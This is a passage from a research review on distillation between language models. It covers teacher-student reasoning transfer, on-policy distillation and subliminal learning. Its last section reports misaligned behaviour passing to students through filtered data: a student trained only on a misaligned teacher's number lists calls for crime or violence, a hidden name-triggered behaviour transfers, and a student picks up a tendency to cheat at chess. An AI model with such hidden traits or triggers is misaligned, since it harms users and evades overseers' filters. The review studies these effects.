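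Students may find it easier to follow the teacher on easy problems, so teacher sentences could be linked to correct answers without causing them. Liu and colleagues tested the link by training students on the solutions that contained the most teacher sentences. These students scored 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on four mathematics tests than students trained on randomly chosen solutions. Choosing solutions by their number of teacher sentences also favours long ones, which may explain some of the improvement.

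The tracing depends on a sentence's wording as well as the reasoning method behind it. If the teacher writes "Wait, let me check" where the original student would have written "I'll verify this", the sentence counts as the teacher's, even though both models would have checked their work.

### Changes inside the student

Activations can show whether distillation changes more than wording. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, before and after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a separate vector in each model, and the relative size of the two vectors shows where the feature belongs:

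share = size in distilled model / (size in original model + size in distilled model)

A share of 0.5 means the models have the feature equally, and a share near 1 means only the distilled model has it. Most of the 32,768 features were close to 0.5. The features most specific to the distilled models included ones for noticing a possible mistake and for checking a calculation.

Baek and Tegmark tested what these features do by removing those that were active on words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively" and had a share above 0.5. The distilled model's logits for those words dropped sharply, while the original model's hardly changed. Some difference was inevitable because they had picked features with larger vectors in the distilled model. Strengthening one feature made the distilled model check its answer to "What is 5-1?" again and again, and strengthening another made its reasoning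 short and direct.

Distillation therefore gave the student new internal features that control how long it reasons and when it reconsiders. But a feature can make a model write "Wait" without helping it find a mistake. The researchers also compared the student only with the same model before distillation, so the study doesn't show that R1 has the same features.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with its teacher using attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens. Some heads repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan or question a result. The researchers found these heads in each model and scored every sentence by how much attention it received from them later in the text.

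The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1, and the student was Llama 3.2 3B. Both read 128 of the teacher's solutions. The correlation between their rankings of the sentences rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after it on mathematics problems, and from 0.67 to 0.71 on general knowledge questions. Their top five sentences also overlapped more after distillation. The overlap rose from roughly 2.5 to 2.9 sentences in mathematics and from 1.9 to 2.4 in general knowledge.

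Most of the agreement between student and teacher about which sentences matter was there before distillation, perhaps because some sentences are obviously important to any model that reads the solution. Hartman and colleagues take the increase after distillation as evidence that the student inherits the teacher's key sentences, but it might also come from practice with long reasoning in general. Training another copy of the student on a different teacher's reasoning would show how much of the increase is specific to this teacher.

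### How long students reason on each problem

A student that had acquired its teacher's method should reason longer on the problems where its teacher reasons longer. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, correlated the length of models' reasoning with the time people took on the same problems, which included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about cause and effect. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For six models from the Qwen and Llama families, it was 0.53 before distillation from R1 and 0.34 afterwards.

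The students' reasoning didn't become more like R1's in this respect either. The correlation between which problems they wrote most about and which R1 did fell from 0.39 to 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, though, the students wrote about as much as R1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the students had copied the length of R1's reasoning but had not learned when to reason at length. Their average accuracy still rose from 85.7% to 90.0%.

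The researchers explain the result with a "Linear Inflation Law", in which distillation multiplies a model's output by about 2.44 regardless of difficulty. This can't explain why the correlation fell. They calculated the correlation from the logarithm of length, and:

log(2.44 × length) = log(2.44) + log(length)

Multiplying every length by the same number would add a constant to every logarithm and leave the correlation at 0.53. The correlation fell to 0.34, so the students must have lengthened some answers much more than others. The figure of 2.44 comes from the number of tokens divided by accuracy, averaged over problems, so we can infer little from it about any single problem.

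Li, Cao and colleagues found that a distilled student did write more when problems were harder. Before training, their model wrote an average of 684 tokens on a standard mathematics test and 825 on AIME. After training on QwQ's solutions, it wrote 3,972 and 15,902, about 6 and 19 times as much. Hu and colleagues' study covered a different range of difficulty, and many of its problems were easy for the students, which averaged 98% on arithmetic. A student might write more on a hard test than on an easy one without matching the small differences in how long people spend on easy problems.

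Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira (2025), in *Cognitive Flow*, also found that students departed from their teacher mainly on easy problems. They had a language model label each step of a solution, for example as calculation or verification, and calculated how often one kind of step followed another. They then compared three of R1's students with R1 itself on 748 mathematics problems. The control was QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. In the table, a lower divergence means a closer match to R1:

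| Problems | R1's three students | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 1.36–1.83 | 0.27 |
| High school | 0.07–0.11 | 0.07 |
| College | 0.29–0.78 | 0.26 |

On elementary problems, the students used about 20% fewer tokens for checking than R1. Matos and colleagues suggest that the students had learned R1's approach to difficult problems but not how to adapt it to simple ones. One student had the same size and underlying design as QwQ, and both ran in the same compressed form, so neither size nor compression explains that student's divergence. However, comparing figures across the three levels is risky because each level used a different set of labels.

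At high-school level, QwQ matched R1's order of steps about as well as R1's own students did. Since a model with different training can arrive at the same order, a close match is weak evidence that a student took its method from its teacher.

The sharpest conflict is between the sentence tracing, where students follow their teacher on new problems, and the study of human effort, where they diverge from it. Model size can't be the reason, because both studies include the same 7-billion-parameter student of R1. But the AIME and GPQA problems in the tracing are much harder than the arithmetic and syllogisms in the study of effort. The two studies also use different measures, and a student can write sentences its teacher assigns high probability while writing too many of them on one problem and too few on another. Tracing this student's sentences on the arithmetic problems and measuring its reasoning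 length on AIME would show how much of the conflict comes from the task and how much from the measure.

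## How alike must teacher and student be?

Most students in the previous section trained on text their teachers wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so the teacher can help only with passages the student produces. This works much better for some pairs of models than for others.

### Scoring the student's own text

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, write the training objective as a sum of reverse KL divergences:

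loss = average over prompts and student answers of Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

Here pₜ is the student's next-token distribution at position t of its own answer, and qₜ is the teacher's distribution at the same position. To measure how alike the two models are, the researchers list each model's k most probable tokens at every position, usually with k = 16, and calculate the overlap ratio:

overlap ratio = average over positions of (number of tokens on both lists) / k

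Suppose a student has just written a wrong sum, and only four tokens could plausibly come next:

| Token | Student | Teacher | Score: log(teacher / student) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.69 | −0.05 |
| Then | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| Hence | 0.08 | 0.02 | −1.39 | −0.06 |
| Wait | 0.02 | 0.50 | +3.22 | +0.08 |

With k = 3, the student's list is "So", "Then" and "Hence", and the teacher's is "Wait", "So" and "Then". The lists share two tokens, so the overlap ratio at this position is 2/3. The reverse KL divergence is about 0.62.

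In the cheapest version of the method, the teacher scores only the token that the student happened to write. Here the student would get a negative score 98% of the time, and would get the large positive score for "Wait" only once in 50 tries. Averaged over many tries, the push on each token's logit is:

push = student's probability × (score + KL divergence)

With forward KL, the push on "Wait" would be the teacher's probability minus the student's, or 0.48, about six times the push with reverse KL. The difference grows as the student's probability for the token falls. If the student gave "Wait" only 0.02%, and "Hence" the rest, the forward push would be 0.50 and the reverse push about 0.002. Reverse KL can therefore teach a student to choose better among tokens to which it already gives appreciable probability, but can hardly teach it a token it would almost never write.

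### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues first compared two teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student with no post-training. Both teachers had 4 billion parameters and did about equally well on competition mathematics. One was the standard Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off. The researchers made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4-billion-parameter base model. The second teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start and produced a more accurate student. The two overlap ratios later converged, but the difference in accuracy remained.

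The researchers conclude that teacher and student need compatible "thinking patterns". They measure these patterns only by overlap in token choices, so models with compatible patterns needn't share internal steps or even solve problems by the same method. The comparison is also flawed because the better teacher had already been trained on the 17,000 problems used for distillation. The researchers later found that using a teacher's own training problems improves the result, so some of this teacher's advantage may have come from the problems.

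High overlap isn't enough on its own. In the main experiment, the student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same pipeline, R1-Distill-7B, was a stronger mathematician but didn't improve the student at all. JustRL-1.5B, a slightly weaker teacher, closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the student:

share of gap closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

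JustRL-1.5B is the student itself after further reinforcement learning, so some setting of the student's weights reproduces it exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to match one with 7 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-7B became a much better teacher for the same student after more reinforcement learning. Two Qwen3 teachers with 4 billion parameters showed the same contrast. Li, Zuo and colleagues infer that, to teach well, a teacher must have learned something the student's own training didn't cover, and that a higher score due to size alone isn't enough.

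They then reversed the experiment and made JustRL-1.5B the student. With R1-Distill-1.5B as its teacher, JustRL fell back almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because it was copying a weaker model. But it fell to about the same level with R1-Distill-7B as its teacher, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL. Training moves the student's probabilities on its own text towards the teacher's, regardless of whether the answers are correct. The two R1 models evidently gave similar probabilities on that text despite their difference in accuracy.

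The reason R1-Distill-7B couldn't improve the original student is less clear. Its scores did reflect correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect solution by the student, it gave the correct one a higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL. Yet the gradients were much smaller than with JustRL. Li, Zuo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the 7B teacher's scores at different tokens pushed the student's weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. A simpler possibility is that there was little to correct, because the loss was already low when training began.

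### What changes in a successful run

As the student learned from JustRL, the overlap ratio (the share of 16 tokens that student and teacher had in common) rose from about 72% to more than 91%. The student's uncertainty also moved closer to the teacher's. Neither measure improved when the student learned from R1-Distill-7B.

To find out which tokens mattered, the researchers repeated the successful run but calculated the loss only on tokens on both lists. The student did nearly as well as before. It did consistently worse when they used only the tokens on just one list.

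The shared tokens held between 97% and 99% of both models' probability throughout training. The remaining tokens were too improbable to have much effect, so this result is close to what the formula for the push would predict. For the same reason, the rise from 72% to 91% mostly involved tokens that neither model would often write. The overlap ratio may therefore be more a sign that training is working than the reason it works. In one experiment, problems from the teacher's own training produced a better student but a lower overlap ratio, although the student put more of its probability on the shared tokens.

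Overlap can also be too high. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) compares several kinds of teacher on science questions and on tasks that use software tools. Some teachers were copies of the student that could see the correct answer or feedback on earlier attempts. Two kinds of these copies started with at least 85% overlap, which left them little to teach the student, and they produced almost no improvement. The largest improvement came at moderate overlap, from a copy of the student with a "soft prompt", a set of trained vectors that the model reads as if they were part of its prompt.

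### Bringing the student closer first

If low overlap is the problem, the student could first learn to write more like its teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues returned to the standard Qwen3-4B, the less effective of their first two teachers, and trained the base student on 200,000 of its solutions before on-policy distillation. The student then started distillation with much higher overlap and stayed ahead of a student that had skipped this training.

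However, the student with the warm-up also received 200,000 more examples from its teacher, so some of its lead may come from the extra training rather than a better match. A fairer comparison would give the other student an equal amount of additional on-policy training.

A small change to the prompt also helped. The teacher, JustRL, was trained on prompts that ended with one standard instruction, while the distillation prompts used another. Switching to the teacher's version raised both overlap and accuracy. Because the problems stayed the same, the gain more likely came from the teacher giving more useful scores on text that resembles its training prompts than from new knowledge.

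A student's solution also becomes less familiar to the teacher as it gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off long student solutions at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Distillation worked best when they limited answers to between 3,000 and 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, the overlap ratio eventually collapsed, and the problem began near the end of the answers. Two models may therefore be alike enough for distillation on short solutions but not on long ones.

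### Do the teacher's scores favour correct answers?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, measure a teacher's usefulness differently. They average its scores over all the tokens in each of the student's solutions, and then calculate:

informativeness = average score of correct solutions − average score of wrong solutions

If correct solutions average −0.1 and wrong ones −0.3, informativeness is 0.2, and training will tend to favour correct solutions. If informativeness is negative, the teacher is steering the student towards wrong ones.

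The student was again Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The strongest of four teachers was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with further reinforcement learning, and its informativeness stayed negative. The informativeness of a similarly trained 1.7-billion-parameter teacher started out negative but became positive, and this teacher produced the best student. The smaller teacher averaged 50.2% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 65.4% for the larger one, but its student averaged 28.1%, compared with 26.7% for the larger teacher's student. After the researchers capped extreme scores, which stopped single tokens from dominating the training, the two students averaged 28.6% and 28.1%, respectively.

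The stronger teacher was therefore slightly worse, but its student still improved on the base model, which scored 0.4% on AIME 2025 before training. Wang and colleagues describe the student as nearly stagnant, at about 2%, but their results table gives 9.4%, or 13.5% with the cap.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the base student with the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the stronger teacher produced the better student, which averaged 34.4% on four competitions, compared with 33.4% for the other teacher's. They credit the smaller mismatch between the post-trained student and the teacher, an explanation that fits the warm-up result. But nearly all of the one-point lead comes from AIME 2025.

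Informativeness doesn't fully predict success either. R1-Distill-7B scored correct solutions higher by about the same margin as JustRL, but its student still learned nothing. A strong teacher may fail because its scores mislead a student that writes very differently, or because they are sound but too close to what the student already does.

### How much a small student can take in

Wang and colleagues also allowed their models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. Distilled students did clearly better than the undistilled base model with few attempts, but the base model nearly caught up when given many. On-policy distillation, like training on a teacher's text, therefore seems mostly to help a model solve more reliably the problems it could already solve occasionally.

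*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this more systematically, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and three smaller Qwen3 models as students. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, in per cent. "Many attempts" is the share of problems that the student solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts before distillation:

| Student | Thinking mode | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | Many attempts, before | Share of teacher's accuracy, after |
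|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Off | 42.7 | 54.9 | 73.6 | 92 |
| 1.7B | Off | 29.4 | 44.0 | 64.6 | 74 |
| 0.6B | Off | 4.8 | 32.8 | 51.2 | 55 |
| 4B | On | 53.2 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 76 |
| 1.7B | On | 35.8 | 39.2 | 66.4 | 46 |
| 0.6B | On | 23.8 | 29.4 | 59.1 | 34 |

In all 27 combinations of test, student size and training route, the distilled student solved fewer problems in one attempt than it could solve in many attempts before training. At most an eighth of the improvement came from problems the student had never solved before training. Smaller students also stayed further below their teachers.

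The limit set by the student's earlier ability depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed, and it can change. On AIME 2026, the share of problems the 4B student could solve in 48 attempts rose from 40% to 70% after distillation with thinking on.

With thinking on, the small students also increasingly failed to end their reasoning and ran into the length limit, because nothing in the teacher's scores made them more likely to stop anywhere new. Where a student did stop, the teacher's median probability of stopping was between 67% and 98%, depending on the student. But in a typical answer that reached the limit, that probability never rose above about one in ten million.

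Training therefore only filtered the stops the students already made, mostly keeping those that followed a correct answer. At the start, about 52% of the 4B student's stops followed a correct answer, compared with 4% of the 0.6B student's. Both soon had few stops left, and late in training the 4B student ended its reasoning in 23% of answers and the 0.6B student in 2%.

Small students can also struggle when the teacher writes the text. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They also compared solutions by a large teacher (72 billion parameters) with solutions by a small one (3 billion). The table gives the difference in the student's average score on five tests, in percentage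 points:

| Student | Long reasoning minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |

Similarly, long reasoning hurt Llama students with 1 and 3 billion parameters and helped those with 8 and 70 billion. Li, Yue and colleagues call this the "small model learnability gap" and say it affects models with up to 3 billion parameters. That limit fits the results for long reasoning, but a large teacher was worse than a smaller one only for students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Differences of less than a point may be due to chance, since the students had only one attempt at each problem.

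The gap depends on a student's earlier training as well as its size. A 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long reasoning than a general student of the same size, and base models lost more than models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that a student learns best from solutions not too far from what it could write itself. Mixing long and short solutions also helped. The 3B Qwen student averaged 40.3% after training on long solutions, 43.4% after short ones, and 45.9% after a mix in which a fifth were long.

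### Common origin

One way to get a well-matched teacher and student is to make both from the same starting weights. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this matters for on-policy distillation. It calls two models same-origin only if both come from the same trained checkpoint or one comes from the other. By this definition, R1-Distill-7B and R1-Distill-1.5B have different origins, although they come from the same pipeline.

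In one comparison, the student, R1-Distill-7B, was trained with each of two teachers. Polaris-7B was the same model after further reinforcement learning. Light-R1-14B was larger, had higher scores and came from a different checkpoint. Each teacher scored the student's answers to mathematics problems in English. With Polaris, the student came close to its teacher's level on English problems, Chinese problems, and chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next. With Light-R1-14B, it ended up much weaker and barely improved on the chains.

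Students with a same-origin teacher also improved at programming about as much from mathematics prompts as from programming prompts, while students with a teacher of a different origin improved much more from programming prompts. The overlap ratio started higher for same-origin pairs and rose during training, while for other pairs it stayed flat or fell. Li, Kong and colleagues conclude that a same-origin teacher changes the student's behavior in general, whereas other teachers mostly change its behavior on the kind of text used in training.

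In one experiment, a student learned from two teachers. Light-R1-14B scored its mathematics answers, and Polaris scored its science answers and its responses to instructions. When the researchers increased the share of mathematics prompts from about a quarter to about three-quarters, the student got worse at mathematics on all four tests. It had been learning mathematics from Polaris, which is strong in the subject, even though Polaris was scoring only its other answers.

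A teacher that shares its student's origin can pass on its weaknesses as easily as its strengths. JustRL-1.5B is worse at science than the student it came from, and distilling from it lowered that student's science score whether the prompts were about science or mathematics. Common origin also affects hidden traits, but these results concern ordinary skills that tests can measure.

In the main comparisons, the teacher of a different origin was also the larger one, so some of its disadvantage may come from size. Light-R1-14B isn't a bad teacher in general, since it taught R1-Distill-14B, the model it came from, very well. But that student was also the same size as its teacher. A convincing test would compare two teachers of the same size and accuracy, only one of which shared the student's checkpoint.

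Even the models of different origin in these comparisons were closely related, since all were Qwen models trained on R1's solutions. Other studies compare more distant pairs. *CompassOPD* (2026) used two Qwen3.5 teachers, with 4 and 35 billion parameters, to train a Qwen3-4B student. On several tests, the stronger teacher's student did no better than the weaker teacher's, and sometimes slightly worse. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from a teacher in another family improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student, but less than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

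Off-policy distillation seems to depend less on a common origin. Both Qwen and Llama models have been trained on R1's written solutions. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used a Llama model distilled from R1 to teach a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise news articles. Training on about 400 of the teacher's answers closed 58% of the gap in summary quality. A non-reasoning Llama teacher of the same size produced no improvement over the untrained student. Neither teacher shared the student's origin, so the teacher's abilities mattered more than common origin in this case, although the study covers only one task and 93 test articles.

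The formula for the push may explain the difference. When a student trains on a token the teacher wrote, the push is large even if the student would never have chosen that token. With reverse KL on the student's own text, the push for such a token is close to zero.

### Learning from a teacher that makes different mistakes

Goel and colleagues found that likeness can also be a disadvantage. They used weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels examples for a larger one. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each already fine-tuned on the task at hand, with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before each of the 180 runs, they calculated CAPA, a measure of how much two models agree beyond what their accuracies predict.

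The less alike the two models were, the more the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and improvement. Part of this correlation comes from differences in accuracy, because a supervisor that is much better at a task than the student will give different answers and the student will have more to learn. After allowing for the accuracy gap, the effect was still significant but much smaller, with a correlation of −0.35, so likeness accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation in improvement.

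The supervisors were smaller than the students but more accurate at first. On average, they were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the students before training. After training, the students reached 82.5%, surpassing their supervisors.

To see where the improvement came from, Goel and colleagues also trained the strong models on the true answers. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the model trained on true answers got right, the students trained by supervisors were right 71.9% of the time, and they must have used their own knowledge to do so. On questions that the supervisor got right and the model trained on true answers got wrong, these students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that the supervisor had and the student lacked. But a strong model trained in a slightly different way might get some of these questions right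 by chance, so 42.2% is probably an upper limit on what the supervisors passed on.

### Why both findings can be true

The overlap ratio and CAPA measure different things. Two models that always disagree on true-or-false questions can still have an overlap ratio of 1, the highest possible, for k = 2 if "true" and "false" are the two most probable tokens for both. Similarly, two models could have almost the same most probable tokens throughout a long solution but rank different ones first at the few points that decide the answer.

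Such a teacher would be close to ideal for on-policy distillation. The student already considers the tokens that the teacher prefers, so the teacher's scores can change its behaviour, and the teacher's preferences differ from the student's where it matters. JustRL fits this description because it started as a copy of the student and then learned more mathematics. R1-Distill-7B overlapped enough with the student but offered too little that was new on the student's text. Light-R1-14B had skills that its smaller student could not learn from scores alone.

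This explanation fits the results, but the experiments are too different to confirm it. Goel and colleagues trained their students on labels, not on scores for long written solutions. In ordinary training on labels, a student that gives the labelled answer a probability of 2% still gets a push of 0.98 toward that answer, so it needs much less prior agreement with its teacher. Their supervisors were also smaller than the students, while most of the on-policy teachers were at least as large. They tested a range of language tasks, while the on-policy studies mostly used mathematics.

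The evidence also differs in kind. The on-policy results come from a handful of model pairs, and the teachers often differ in several ways at once. Goel and colleagues have many more runs, but these show only a correlation. They point out that proving a cause would require making one model less like another without making it less capable. A more practical test would use on-policy distillation with several teachers that have the same accuracy and the same overlap with the student but make different mistakes. If the student improved most with the teachers whose mistakes were least like its own, such differences would matter in on-policy distillation too.

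## Which unintended traits pass from teacher to student?

A student trained on text in which its teacher praises owls will learn to praise owls. Developers who don't want this can delete the passages that mention owls. But some traits reach the student through text that never mentions them. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model came to prefer owls after training on lists of numbers from an owl-loving copy of itself. They call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to that trait.

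### Owls from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a fuller account in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in April. Their teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before every request) telling it that it loved owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, collected 30,000 replies, and kept only those in a strict format of digits, spaces and basic punctuation. This filter removed between 23% and 38% of the replies, depending on the teacher. The student, GPT-4.1 nano without the instruction, trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

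When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl 12% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to prefer owls, it did so more than 60% of the time. Students also shifted towards their teacher's choice when the teacher preferred one of four other animals or five kinds of tree. Numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, or from one that preferred something else, had no comparable effect.

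A malicious character can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which earlier research had found can make a model hostile in general. They then had this teacher generate numbers and discarded every reply that contained any of 34 numbers with dark associations, such as 666. The student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers, such as calls for crime or violence, to nearly 10% of neutral questions like "hey I feel bored". The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and below 1% for students of two similarly trained but well-behaved teachers. The test questions also asked for a list of words, which made them more like the training prompts and strengthened the effect.

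The researchers repeated this with written solutions to school mathematics problems. They kept only solutions that had correct answers and that GPT-4.1 judged harmless, but about 8% of the answers from the student trained on them were still misaligned. Because the solutions contain words, a visible clue is harder to rule out than with numbers. One solution that passed the filter contained nothing malicious but used the variable name "smith_pies" in the middle of plain arithmetic, perhaps a trace of the teacher's training on code.

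Several checks suggest that the numbers have no hidden meaning that a model could pick up just by reading them. When Cloud and colleagues put the same number lists into GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, the model's favourite animal didn't change. A model used to identify the teacher's trait from the data did no better than chance. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, which means much of the signal lay in their order.

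### Why a shared starting point is enough

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that applies to any neural network. In it, the teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step that lowers some loss, such as one that rewards liking owls. The student then takes one gradient step towards matching the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. If the teacher's step is small enough, the student's step also lowers that loss for the student, except in the rare case where the two steps are exactly perpendicular.

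The proof is short. Let J(x) be the matrix that records how much each output for input x changes with each weight.

1. Because the two models started out identical, their outputs for x now differ by about ε · J(x)d.
2. With squared error as the student's loss, the gradient passes this difference back through the same matrix. The student's step s is therefore proportional to the average over x of J(x)ᵀ · ε · J(x)d.
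3. The inner product of the two steps tells us whether they point the same way:

s · d ∝ ε · average over x of ‖J(x)d‖²

4. A square can't be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. Since d points straight downhill on the teacher's loss, a small step with a positive component along d lowers that loss too.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models, another matrix appears between the two copies of J(x), but the result still can't be negative.

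Suppose a teacher and a student both start as the same tiny model, with two weights, a and b, set to 0. The model's liking for owls is a, and its score for writing a certain number is a + b. Training the teacher to like owls raises a to 0.1, which also raises its number score to 0.1. The student is trained only to match that number score. Both weights affect the score equally, so gradient descent raises each of them to 0.05. The student then matches the teacher's number score, and its liking for owls has also risen to 0.05. If the student had calculated its number score as b − a, the same training would have moved a to −0.05, and it would have liked owls less.

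That last case shows why the starting point matters. If two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs mostly reflects how they differed before the teacher acquired its trait, and the student's weights also affect its outputs differently from the teacher's. The theorem then doesn't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't rule it out either, because it shows only that a shared start is sufficient. It also covers a single small training step on full outputs, whereas the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text.

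An experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits comes closer to the theorem. Cloud and colleagues gave the network 50 extra outputs with no assigned meaning and trained the teacher on digits in the usual way. They then trained a student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. If the student had the teacher's starting weights, it learned to recognise digits well without seeing any. A student with different starting weights failed, but it recovered part of the effect if it had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs, so similar behaviour at the start can partly substitute for identical weights.

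### A direction in the student's activations

The theorem doesn't show what changes inside a language model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, the kind of direction that researchers add to a model's activations to make it sound happier. They calculated two directions for each trait:

teacher's direction = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt

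student's direction = average activations after training − average activations before training

The cosine similarity between the two rose steadily as the student trained. It stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

Blank and colleagues then intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the teacher's direction while it wrote the numbers, its student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its prompt. When they replaced the prompt with the direction, the student acquired the trait. Adding the student's direction to an untrained model also produced the trait, and undoing the change along that direction in a trained student removed more than half of it.

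This account explains how training on numbers can give a student a preference for owls. Adding an "owl" direction to a model changes what it writes about animals, but also has arbitrary side effects on everything else it writes. For example, an earlier study by Zur and colleagues found that raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for "087". The filter removes the effects on animals and leaves the side effects. The student learns the direction because it helps to reproduce those side effects, and its preferences among animals change as a result. However, pairs like "owl" and "087" can't be the whole signal, because Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer still occurs without them.

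The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B and found a correlation of 0.75 between how well a direction steered the model and how strongly the student acquired the preference. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them either.

Students sometimes learn the subject of a teacher's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained students on numbers from teachers that either loved or hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teacher 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The result was different for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite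 65% of the time if their teacher loved it but only 3% if their teacher hated it. When Amjith and colleagues added one constant vector to every token in the original model, its representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the trait about twice as far as the student's had, as we would expect if students mainly learn a direction.

Blank and colleagues had less success explaining how training installs the direction. Their students acquired preferences only when training used an adaptive optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight, and updated small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights. Other researchers have since produced the effect with plain gradient descent and with full fine-tuning, so neither condition is necessary.

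### Skills, triggers and cheating

Subliminal learning can pass on a liking for owls, a trait that a short instruction is enough to produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) asked whether it can also pass on traits that no simple instruction produces.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to count how often a letter occurs in a string of about a dozen words. The teacher then answered everyday requests, and the researchers kept 11,000 answers after removing any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. Training a student from the same base model on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models, the student reached 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests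 scored 26.6%. The best instruction the researchers found raised the original model's accuracy only to 29.8%.

Other traits passed only in part:

| Trait | Training data | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Numbers | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | Numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |
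| Predicting the outputs of a random network (share of variance explained) | Lists of words, everyday answers | almost no valid answers | 0.38 | 0.92 |

None of the students answered in French when the name was a man's, so they had learned the trigger along with the behaviour. The students in the table were trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens. When trained on sampled text alone, the student of the random network learned to answer in the right format, with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variance.

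The steering account may not fully explain these skills. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on letter counting, and it scored 48.8%, lower than the best student. On strings where the letter appeared 11 to 15 times, more often than in any of the teacher's training examples, the vector scored 0% and the student 11.1%. But the vector acted on only one layer and one token, so a combination of several vectors might do better.

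### When the base models differ

If a student learns its teacher's side effects, a model with different side effects should learn nothing, and this is roughly what the first studies found. Cloud and colleagues tried every pairing of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o, and also paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B. They tested only preferences for animals that each model could pass to a copy of itself. Students reliably picked up a preference when the teacher was the same model but not when it was a different one, except that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other. An OpenAI developer has said that those two share their starting weights.

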